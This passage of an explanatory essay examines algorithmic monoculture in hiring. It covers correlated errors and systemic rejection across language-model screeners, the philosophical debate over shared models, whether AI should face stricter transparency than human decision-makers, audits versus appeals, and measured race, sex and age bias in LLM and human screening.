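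The gaps between groups are clearer evidence of bias, because every group had the same qualifications. Across the eight groups, the systemic rejection rate ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained ones. With the post-trained models, it averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training makes inequality worse. The difference between the most and least rejected groups did grow, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their rejection rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

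The base models are also an odd baseline. No employer would screen applicants with a model that has not learned to follow instructions, and for two of the ten, how well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy had no detectable effect on the choice. Models that choose almost at random will rarely agree about anyone, so part of the increase reflects models learning to do the task.

The 17.3% figure comes from a test in which each profile had one rival for one vacancy, and the weaker of two applicants should lose most of the time. A real applicant meets different rivals at every employer, so the figure doesn't mean that one applicant in six would fail to find work. When the researchers instead asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, systemic rejection among the post-trained models was between 47% and 55%, depending on the group. The rate therefore depends heavily on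 the design of the test, but older applicants were at a disadvantage in both versions.

All ten models were open and fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The leading commercial models may treat older applicants differently from these ten. If the link between accuracy and similarity also holds for hiring, the commercial models would agree even more about applicants' qualifications, but that would not show whether they share the bias against older applicants.

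### What would several vendors change for applicants?

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 language models from five companies, all from 2024 or earlier. The models rated 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the 20 firms each chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, about 20% got none.

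Using different models gave most applicants another chance, but far more applicants were rejected by every firm than if the models had made independent decisions. As Kim and colleagues point out, some of the résumés may have been a poor fit for the job, and 20% of 60 is only 12 résumés. Somewhat more applicants were rejected by every firm when the firms used different models from one company, or the latest model from each company, than when they picked models at random. These differences were small compared with the effect of every firm using the same model.

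The results changed when each firm had one vacancy. With 30 vacancies and 60 applicants, 30 people got jobs however similar the models were, because a firm whose first choice went elsewhere made an offer to the next person on its list. With a single model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better, since several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with the time to send many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one model.

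Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and found that the models resemble one another but that changing the prompt produces some diversity, so employers may not need different models to get some variety. They also have little reason to seek variety for its own sake. In the paper's simulated market, firms hired the best applicants, as rated by people, when they all used the latest models, even though those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did. An employer that chose a less accurate model to be different would make worse hires, while most of the benefit would go to applicants whom other employers had turned down.

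## Is it harmful in itself for everyone to be judged by the same model?

Some philosophers think that sharing one model can harm people even if the model is as accurate as the managers it replaces and treats men, women and every ethnic group alike. Others reply that when there are more applicants than jobs, some applicants won't get one no matter who judges them. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because inspection can find a fault in a model but can do little about harm that comes from everyone using the same model.

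### From one arbitrary rejection to many

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman published the most prominent argument against shared models in 2022. They begin with a single employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason, meaning one that does not serve the employer's own aims. For example, an employer who wants good accountants might interview only people who enjoy puns. Creel and Hellman argue that this alone wrongs nobody. A rejected accountant would have to claim that employers owe applicants a duty to pursue the employers' own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see where such a duty would come from. An employer does wrong applicants by rejecting them for their race or by ignoring criteria it promised to use, but the wrong is then the discrimination or the broken promise.

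Models can pick up arbitrary criteria by accident. If the training data include four graduates of a small college who all happened to do badly at work, the model may learn to mark down everyone from that college. If most employers use the model, the college's graduates lose access to much of the job market. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, because jobs and loans determine so much of what people can do with their lives. An arbitrary criterion cannot justify it, and even one that helps employers may not, since it shows only that the exclusion is useful to them.

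Passing a fairness test does not answer this objection, because correlated errors can fall evenly across all the groups that the test compares.

The objection is weaker when only a few employers share the model, or when less is at stake than a job or a loan. Creel and Hellman leave open which moral theory best explains the harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that Creel uses contractualism in a later manuscript. On that theory, a system is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. People whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to someone else.

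### The case of Kyle Behm

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a similar argument about scale in the book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). In 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*, a podcast interview, O'Neil says the algorithms to worry about are widespread, secret and destructive, so that one design mistake becomes unfair to a huge population. The book's example from hiring is Kyle Behm, a student who applied online for hourly jobs at seven companies in 2012. All seven turned him down, according to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?*

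Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. In *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, a Wall Street Journal article, Weber and Dwoskin report that an employee at the supermarket chain Kroger told him he had scored "red" on its personality test, a sign that he might ignore customers when upset. According to O'Neil, Behm told his father that some questions resembled those in a mental health assessment he had taken in hospital. His father, a lawyer, filed discrimination complaints against all seven companies.

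Weber and Dwoskin confirm a common vendor for only two of the seven companies, Kroger and the pet-shop chain PetSmart, although in Hedden and Raghavan's retelling every company used the same algorithm. The other five may have bought different tests with similar questions, since most such tests go back to one psychological model from the 1930s. In that case, the tests' errors could be correlated even without a shared vendor.

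Behm's complaint was also about disability, a trait that US law protects, so his treatment may have been discrimination. Creel and Hellman's argument would apply to him even if he had scored poorly because of a trait that the law doesn't protect.

### Spreading the errors at random

Creel and Hellman would welcome a law to stop one company's algorithms from dominating hiring or lending. They doubt it would be enough, because rival models that learn from the same data may reject the same people, so they propose adding randomness.

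Often several models are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, and two models each pick nine of the ten. One model misses Alice and the other misses Juan. An employer has no reason to prefer either model, but if every employer uses the first, Alice never gets an interview. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random for each application, Alice has a 50% chance of an interview with each employer, and the chance that ten employers all miss her is about 1 in 1,000. Each employer still misses one good applicant on average, so the fairer system doesn't make its hiring less accurate.

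The model has to be drawn separately for each employer. If a vendor draws a model once for Alice and sends the result to all its clients, she is no better off. Separate draws also don't help an applicant whom every model in the set rejects. Including less accurate models might give that person a chance, but employers would then make more mistakes overall.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan object that a person can take only one job, so a runner-up at one company may well get the job at the next. The same number of people end up without a job whether the employers use one model or many, as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues in which each firm had one vacancy.

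They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Suppose nothing is known about the models, so every ranking is equally likely. If both firms use the same model, there are six possible rankings, and C gets no job in the two that put C last, a chance of one third.

With separate models, each firm has six possible rankings, which makes 36 pairs. Suppose Firm 1 hires first. C goes without in two situations:

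- Firm 1 ranks A first (2 of its 6 rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (3 of its 6), which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first (2 of 6) and Firm 2 ranks A above C (3 of 6), which gives another 6 pairs.

That makes 12 of 36, again one third. Having separate models gives C a second opinion, but it gives A and B one too.

The result changes if the model has a known fault that counts against one candidate. Suppose the shared model always ranks C last because C's CV is three pages long. C then never gets a job. Now suppose only Firm 1's model has that fault, while Firm 2's ranks people at random. If Firm 1 hires first, it takes A or B, and C has a one-in-two chance with Firm 2. If Firm 2 hires first, C has a one-in-three chance. Two of the three candidates are still hired, but if either order is equally likely, C now gets a job 5/12 of the time, or about 42%.

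So Hedden and Raghavan are right about the number of people without work, and Creel and Hellman are right that a shared fault can hurt the same person every time. Whether that is worse depends on whether it matters who goes without work. If C is the weakest candidate, it may be fine for C to lose every time. But if the model rejects C because of an arbitrary quirk, C suffers all the harm from a mistake that separate models would have spread across several candidates.

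The fixed-jobs argument also does not apply to interviews, because one person can have ten of them. Bommasani and colleagues measured rates of systemic rejection using recommendations rather than jobs, so the argument does not conflict with their results. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared screening model can reduce how many people a human considers. They doubt that this matters much unless it changes who gets the job, although they grant that an interview gives some practice and encouragement.

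They also reject Creel's view that people had a chance only if a human considered them. They point out that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. This comparison seems right for an applicant who could have written a better application, but it is less convincing if the model marks people down for something they cannot change.

The argument assumes that the number of jobs stays the same whichever models employers use. If each firm hired everybody who scored above a fixed mark, separate models would leave fewer people without work, but only by creating more jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect more jobs. They think lending and college admissions work roughly like hiring, since lenders have a limited amount to lend and colleges have a limited number of places. Film awards work differently, because every jury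 can honour the same actor. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Decisions that impose a burden often have no fixed total either. For example, Robodebt had no quota of debts to issue, so each false debt added to the total.

### Excluded groups, chances and repeated rejection

Hedden and Raghavan consider three ways to defend the objection. One is to argue that a shared model is more likely to exclude an entire group. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a group of ten gets nothing if the shared model ranks all ten at the bottom. Separate models can also exclude the whole group, even if they don't all rank it at the bottom, because a person can miss out despite being ranked second by every model if each firm has a different favourite. When all rankings are equally likely, the chance that a given group of ten gets no jobs is about one in 17 trillion, whether the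 firms share a model or use separate ones.

The answer depends on how biased the available models are assumed to be. If every model puts some group at the very bottom, a shared model will always exclude a group, while separate models may not. If no model is that biased, a shared model cannot exclude a whole group, but separate models might do so by chance.

These cases concern total exclusion, but most biases are milder. The earlier formula for averaging out bias implies that a shared model makes a group's share of jobs less predictable even when the number of jobs is fixed, so groups still face the extra risk.

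Another version of the objection is that a shared model makes each person's chance of a job either 0 or 1, whereas separate models give most people a chance somewhere in between. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared model can include randomness, and that separate models involve no randomness if their rankings and the hiring order are fixed.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether fairness requires giving people chances between 0 and 1. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1991 that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that unequal claims call for proportional chances, but they argue that even if Broome is right, a shared model could come closer to his ideal. Suppose two candidates' claims to a job are in the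 proportion 0.9 to 0.1. Giving the job outright to the candidate with the stronger claim puts each person's chance 0.1 away from the ideal, while tossing a coin puts it 0.4 away.

That example depends on a big difference in merit. If the claims are 0.6 and 0.4, a coin toss is only 0.1 away from the ideal, while giving the stronger candidate the job for certain is 0.4 away. The two methods are equally far from the ideal when the stronger claim is 0.75. An employer with thousands of applications probably has many applicants near the cut-off whose merits hardly differ, and Broome's principle supports some randomness in choosing among them.

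The last version of the argument is that a shared model will leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent model responds to new qualifications and recent work. When a shared ranking changes who is at the bottom, it also changes who goes without a job. Separate rankings can reverse completely and still leave the same person jobless. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C while Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B goes without. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B goes without again. Separate models may also keep choosing the same people if together they identify the best candidates accurately.

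These examples show that variety doesn't guarantee turnover. But a better CV is of little use if the shared model has a permanent fault, such as marking people down for a past illness. With separate models, applicants can avoid that fault as long as some of the models lack it.

### Does a shared model lead to worse hires?

Sharing a model may hurt employers too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

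One of their models of error, the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. As an illustration, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. For a human evaluator, each wrongly ordered pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5. For the algorithm, the factor is 0.46. The human evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire depends on what both firms do:

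| | Other firm uses a human evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, they get 61.8 each, less than the 62.1 each would get if both used human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

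The loss comes from the second hire. Suppose a committee has ranked the candidates and hired its first choice. For its second hire, it can take the next name on the list or meet again the next day and rank everyone afresh. If the same person comes top again, the new second choice is on average as good as the old second choice. If someone else comes top, the committee can hire that person, who is usually better than the old second choice. Two firms with separate evaluators get the benefit of this second ranking, which they lose if they share one algorithm.

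Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox can arise at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. But the paradox doesn't arise if the algorithm is too accurate. In the example, the firms do better by sharing the algorithm once it ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time.

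The difference can be much larger with many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a market in which applicants also have preferences among firms. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus some random error. With a shared model, each applicant has one score and gets an offer if it is above the cut-off. With separate models, only the highest of an applicant's many scores has to be above the cut-off, but the cut-off is higher, so the same number of people get jobs.

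Suppose true values run from 0 to 1, and each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A single score typically misses the true value by about 0.3. If 25 firms score someone independently, the highest score will be about 0.46 above the true value, give or take 0.04. Because the highest score is too high by nearly the same amount for almost everyone, ranking people by it puts them in almost the right order. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, firms using separate models come to hire only the best applicants, provided that very large errors are rare enough. If very large errors are too common, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and in the extreme case the market hires people at random.

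As in the simulation by Kim and colleagues, a shared model gets successful applicants jobs they like better and reduces the advantage of sending many applications. That advantage often goes to people who are already better off. US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications through one shared application system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. But a shared model also makes some strong applicants more likely to end up with no job, because a single bad score shuts them out.

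Peng and Garg tested the predictions with models that used personal data to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold. Separate models picked better applicants than any of the corresponding shared models in 47 of 50 comparisons in Texas, but in only 19 of 50 in California. They suggest that the errors in California may not have met the assumption about rare large errors.

These theoretical advantages depend on independent errors, which the tests of language models in the previous section did not find. Hedden and Raghavan add that people make correlated errors too, for example by overrating attractive candidates. They also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm that seeks information its rivals lack can find good candidates they missed.

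*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each firm chooses its source of advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the two-firm paper.) The result holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advice, and no better general guarantee is possible. In the worst case, only two candidates are worth anything, and each firm prefers a tool that reliably finds just one of them, although a vaguer tool would have led the firms to hire both.

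A guarantee of half is not very reassuring, and it assumes that every source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places the others. A biased model can violate this. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for some bias by letting the right order be only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one. The best outcome is then at most

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

times as good as the selfish one. If a model can put a pair in the wrong order five times for every four times it gets the order right, δ is 0.2 and the limit rises from 2 to about 2.6. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The reassurance is therefore weakest for the kind of model that most needs inspection.

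### Combining many models into one

A shared model could keep the accuracy benefits of variety by combining the judgements of many models. In the simplest version, the firms pool their scores and all use the average. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, and scores whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined model picked the best people, separate models did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared model did somewhat worse than either. Every decision by the combined model used all the firms' information, rather than a single firm's score.

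Averaging ten independent scores would reduce the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16, but averaging correlated scores reduces it less. If nine models' errors have a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli found on the main test of language models, the earlier formula gives 0.5 × √(0.39 + 0.61/9), or about 0.34. Adding more models could not bring it below 0.31. Averaging also does not remove any bias that all the models share.

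Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining the judgments of several models or managers is always practical. One model may need a personality test and another a search of social media, and paying for both may not be worthwhile. Combining managers' judgments would mean asking every manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

Averaging several models' scores reduces mistakes, but an applicant whom the average misjudges gets the same bad score everywhere. Choosing among the models at random doesn't change each employer's error rate, but it keeps the errors from always falling on the same person. An employer that cares only about the quality of its hires would use the average, so applicants may need a rule or a regulator to make employers choose at random.

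### Variety and inspection

The case for using more varied models is different from the case for inspecting them more closely. If the harm comes from everyone being judged by the same model, the remedy is to use more models or add randomness, and an audit that finds no discrimination does not remove it. Replacing one model with twenty may also dilute the harm from a discriminatory fault, but someone still has to find the fault.

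Hedden and Raghavan grant that a shared model might make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because hiring outcomes depend directly on a single ranking. With separate models, outcomes depend on interactions among many rankings and even on which firm hires first. Choosing a model at random also makes auditing harder, because nobody can reproduce a particular rejection unless the employer recorded which model it drew.

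Variety also helps inspection by giving auditors something to compare. If one company's model rejects people whom other companies hire successfully, that suggests a fault in the model. A shared model that always rejects them produces no such evidence. If a good type of candidate does badly in the first few cases, a model that always picks whoever looks best may never try that type again. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to shared models. In their simulations of repeated hiring, separate models learned more about who was good than an ordinary shared model did. A combined model learned about as much as the separate ones and made much better hires while doing so.

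A shared model can also be designed to explore, by giving extra credit to candidates it has little information about. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of one Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which such a rule selected a more diverse group than rules that ranked people only by estimated quality. Hiring these people also gives inspectors evidence about the kinds of applicant the model would otherwise have rejected.

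## People are opaque and biased too, so why inspect AI more strictly?

When a manager rejects a job applicant for "not enough experience", the employer usually cannot check whether that was the real reason. Yet in 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. If people are also biased and their reasons are also hidden, it may be unreasonable to inspect AI more strictly.

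### The double-standard argument

The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues made this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They start from psychological evidence that people often don't know how they reach their own decisions. Hunches and first impressions strongly influence those decisions, and people then make up a plausible reason without realising it. Even judges may settle on an outcome before looking for a precedent.

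Such reasons are still useful, and Zerilli and colleagues use an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to explain why. We can explain a chess computer's move by the physics of its circuits, by the design of its program, or by saying that it wants to protect its queen. People nearly always explain one another in the last way, through beliefs and desires, and we don't expect a manager to justify a decision by describing their brain activity. Software can produce roughly similar explanations for a model. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that driving less at night would have lowered their premium. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that such explanations should be enough for models because they are enough for people.

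A stricter standard can also keep a good tool out of use. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) recounts how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city went back to human judgement in 2018, and its success rate in finding bad pipes fell sharply.

Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that some people can too, such as supreme court judges and leaders who can send an army to war. A wider impact raises the stakes and so calls for a stricter standard, whether a person or a machine decides.

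This reply still allows for inspecting a widely used model very closely. If the standard depends on the stakes, a model that replaces a thousand managers should meet a higher standard than any of them did, and so should a person who made all hundred thousand decisions alone. Zerilli and colleagues oppose a stricter standard only when the reason for it is that the decider is a machine. Even then, they think that if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators could probably hold it to that higher level.

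### What people do after giving a reason

One of the best-known demonstrations that people make up reasons for their choices is also evidence that such reasons have some value. Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons.

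When the researchers later offered the same choice again, however, these people kept picking the face they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect with political opinions. The change in opinion lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for it. So even a false explanation of one decision can predict the next fairly well. A manager's colleagues also expect the manager to apply a stated reason consistently, and will complain if the manager rejects one applicant for lack of experience and hires an equally inexperienced one the next day.

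A screening model's explanation for one score has no similar effect on its next score. These experiments were very different from hiring, though, and a week is a short time. An employer can also check a model's stated reason directly by changing that detail of the application and running the model again.

### When the fault is in the design

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe two situations in which a model should meet a higher standard of transparency than a person. One is when the model's design determines its mistake. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused the automatic stability system to push the nose down. The explanation that the system "believed" the nose was too high is true, but it leaves out that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

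Engineers can find and remove such a flaw in a machine, but not in a manager's brain. Zerilli and colleagues accept that organisations should make important decisions as transparent as they reasonably can. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that this principle requires more transparency from algorithms than from people, because algorithms can be made more transparent.

The other situation is when nobody can put a model's reasons into words. An image-recognition model might depend on the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's, which corresponds to no belief a person could hold. A second program can offer a simpler explanation, but that explanation may not match what the model computes. Günther and Kasirzadeh say inspectors then have to examine the model's design instead.

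The health-risk score supports the point about design. A list of the factors behind one patient's score would not have revealed that the developers had chosen the wrong target, cost instead of need. The argument that a model's reasons can't be put into words is weaker. A description of a network's layers may help an engineer, but it won't tell a rejected applicant what to change. The problem also isn't unique to machines, since nobody can put the activity of a manager's neurons into words either.

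### Familiar faults and strange ones

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be no less transparent than people, but argues that what is hidden in AI is more dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so people are opaque in much the same way and go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that interprets its instructions so strangely that it turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. In more ordinary cases, people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot.

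Research on hiring gives some support to the idea that bias changes faster in language models than in people. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites a review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries, which found that human racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. The bias of language models, however, has changed direction within a few years. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved the profiles with White names 2.1 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, approved those with Black names 0.6 points more often, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap. An inspector who relied on the 2023 result would have wrongly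 expected the 2024 model to favor White names.

Human bias isn't entirely uniform either, since Kline and colleagues found that some companies favoured men and others favoured women. But someone inspecting human recruiters at least knows to check first for bias by sex, race and age.

Hill's premise that AI is diverse is in tension with the worry that everyone will use the same model. Hill grants that the difference between AI and people might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, which changed slowly and had become as predictable as people. If models are becoming more alike, as Goel and colleagues found, that weakens one of Hill's reasons for stricter inspection but strengthens the argument from correlated errors.

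Both worries can be justified if one concerns differences between employers and the other concerns changes over time. Many employers may use the same model and make the same errors, then all switch next year to a new version with different faults. In that case, Hill's argument supports testing every new version, but it gives less reason to keep testing a version that hasn't changed and that handles the same kinds of cases.

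### One person's mind or a whole bureaucracy

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that organisations rarely let one person decide about jobs, loans or university places as they see fit. Organisations use bureaucracies, with written rules, several people in fixed roles, and ways to challenge a decision. The paper therefore rejects the comparison between a model and an individual, which both sides of this debate mostly rely on. It quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that organisations require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable", not because they expect an accurate report of anyone's thoughts. A model that takes over a manager's work should face the same checks for the same reason.

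Automation can remove such checks without anyone intending it. In one US system that decided who should get a state-funded carer, a form asked whether the applicant had any foot problems. An assessor answered no because the applicant was an amputee. A human official who met the applicant could have seen that the answer was absurd, but the software had no field for it. Similarly, a loan officer can listen to someone who says their credit file contains a mistake, but an online form may have no place to say so.

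Barocas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of automation, each with its own problem. When programmers turn existing rules into software, they may misread a rule or have to settle an ambiguity that officials should have settled. When a model imitates past human judgements, such as teachers' essay marks, it can copy their faults. When a model learns its own rules from data, as the health-risk score did, nobody writes the rules down beforehand, so officials never get to debate them.

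Real bureaucracies often fall short of this ideal. Robodebt ran for about four years, even in a large bureaucracy with lawyers and tribunals. In many firms, one busy manager does the first sift of CVs. Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that having to justify a decision to a group ensures good reasons. They cite an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if that person gave a reason, even an empty one like having to make copies.

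The bureaucracy comparison is therefore a reason to raise the standard for models, but not above the standard for people. An employer that used to record its reasons and hear complaints should keep doing so after it buys a model. If the model makes one of these checks impossible, the employer needs another check that works at least as well.

### Audits or appeals

Huq, a law professor, argues for a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a right to have a person look at the case again. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he says that mandatory audits would protect this right better than individual lawsuits.

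One of his reasons is that appeals correct errors only for the people who make them. A grading formula might wrongly lower 100 grades at a rich school and 100 at a poor one. If 40 students at the rich school and 5 at the poor school appeal, and every appeal succeeds, 60 wrong grades remain at the first school and 95 at the second, a gap that the formula alone did not create. Some students with correct grades will appeal too, and a reviewer who raises those grades adds new errors.

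Huq also cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which people who reviewed the results of even simple statistical tools usually made them worse. His own main example partly contradicts this. Between 2013 and 2015, a system called MiDAS, used by Michigan's unemployment agency, tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent on its own. About 85% of these accusations, some 34,000, were false. When officials worked with the system, the false rate was about 44%. That is still terrible, but it is about half the rate without them, so human review seems to have helped when the tool was this bad.

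Even a successful appeal rarely reveals a pattern. If MiDAS had accused 34,000 innocent people and 2% of them had appealed to 100 different officials, each official would have seen about seven cases, few enough to look like ordinary errors. An auditor who drew 200 accusations at random would have found about 170 false ones and could have told the agency to stop. McKenna and Hartzog (2026) argue in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* that lawsuits that compensate people one at a time are unlikely to deal with harms that appear only when a practice becomes widespread, such as the loss of a whole career when every employer's system has the same racial bias.

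An audit can't fully replace appeals, because a person with a false fraud record needs somebody to correct it. But an appeals process is weak evidence that an organisation's decisions are fair.

### Why a model is easier to test than a manager

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that, with the right rules, discrimination can be easier to detect in algorithms than in people. A model's opacity matters less if an inspector can test it on thousands of cases and examine the results. The simplest advantage is that a model leaves more decisions on record than a person does.

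Suppose about half of all applicants pass a screening, and an inspector wants to detect a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups. The number of cases needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the inspector an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The two 0.5s are the shares who pass and fail, and 0.05 is the gap. Because the formula squares the gap, smaller biases take many more cases to detect. Detecting a 2-point gap, about the size of the racial gap that Kline and colleagues measured, takes 9,800 cases per group.

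A manager who decides 200 cases a year, half from each group, would need almost 16 years to decide 3,140 cases. If one group makes up only a tenth of the applicants, the inspector needs about 8,700 cases in all, which would take the same manager more than 43 years. Full-time recruiters are faster. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues hired four professionals who each scored about 250 interviews over 15 days. At that pace, one recruiter would score 3,140 interviews in about 188 days.

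A model that decides a million cases a year reaches about 3,000 cases in a little over a day. Some models take much longer. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, Pymetrics handled roughly 2,800 applications a day but divided them among 555 models, so an average model needed about 20 months to reach the same number.

Inspectors can also pool the decisions of many managers. With a thousand managers and a hundred applications each, they can measure the average bias of the whole staff precisely. But they cannot tell the employer which managers are responsible and need retraining, because with 50 applicants from each group, this test reliably detects an individual manager's bias only when the gap is about 28 points or more.

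An inspector can also run a model again. A manager who sees the same CV twice under two names will probably notice, and may behave better when someone is watching. Researchers avoid this by sending fictitious applications, but that is slow, and Kline and colleagues sent only about 770 per company. In their race test alone, Gao and colleagues got 48,048 decisions from each of 14 models, or about 670,000 in total. They could also hold everything constant except the name.

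The ability to repeat tests has limits as an argument for AI. Gao and colleagues used one set of instructions, and an employer's instructions might change the result. Outsiders can't run a model that the vendor keeps private, and a new version may need new tests. But a regulator can require access to a model, while no law can make a manager answer the same question 48,000 times. An audit is more useful when it is more likely to find a fault, so this is a reason to inspect models more than people even if both are equally biased.

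### Who is more biased on the same task?

The test by Gao and colleagues copied the design of the human experiment closely enough for a rough comparison. GPT-3.5's gap in favour of White names was nearly identical to the average human gap of 2.1 points reported by Kline and colleagues. Gao and colleagues put the human gap at 1.6 points, and conclude that GPT-3.5 was more biased than employers.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. All but one were less biased by race than employers, though usually in the opposite direction. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which had the 3.0-point gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points. The test kept age the same within each pair, so it could not detect the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found. People also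 discriminate by age, at least as severely as by ethnicity, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

Two recent field studies had people and AI assess the same candidates or fill the same kinds of vacancy, and reached different conclusions about which is fairer. Avery and colleagues advertised real technology jobs in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool from a platform that most Fortune 100 companies use both scored the interviews. The AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored men 0.11 standard deviations higher than women, a gap that could be due to chance. The AI also gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and other under-represented applicants, while the recruiters gave them lower ones.

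Men made up 59% of the people interviewed, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. The recruiters therefore put women in the top quarter at about 0.85 times the rate for men, while the AI put men there at about 0.64 times the rate for women. Only the AI's ratio is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so its list needs explaining.

The explanation might be that the women interviewed were better applicants. Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. An applicant whom the AI had scored one standard deviation higher was 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. The same difference in the recruiters' scores corresponded to 4 points. When both scores were in the same calculation, the AI's kept nearly all its predictive value and the recruiters' kept almost none.

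This is evidence that the AI judged applicants better, but it doesn't show whether its preference for women was justified. The AI's scores explained only 2% of the variation in who found a new job. They predicted about equally well for both sexes, but it would be more useful to check whether men and women with the same score did equally well afterwards. The evidence may also be circular, because other employers may have screened these applicants with the same popular tool. Its scores would then help predict who got hired even if the scores were wrong.

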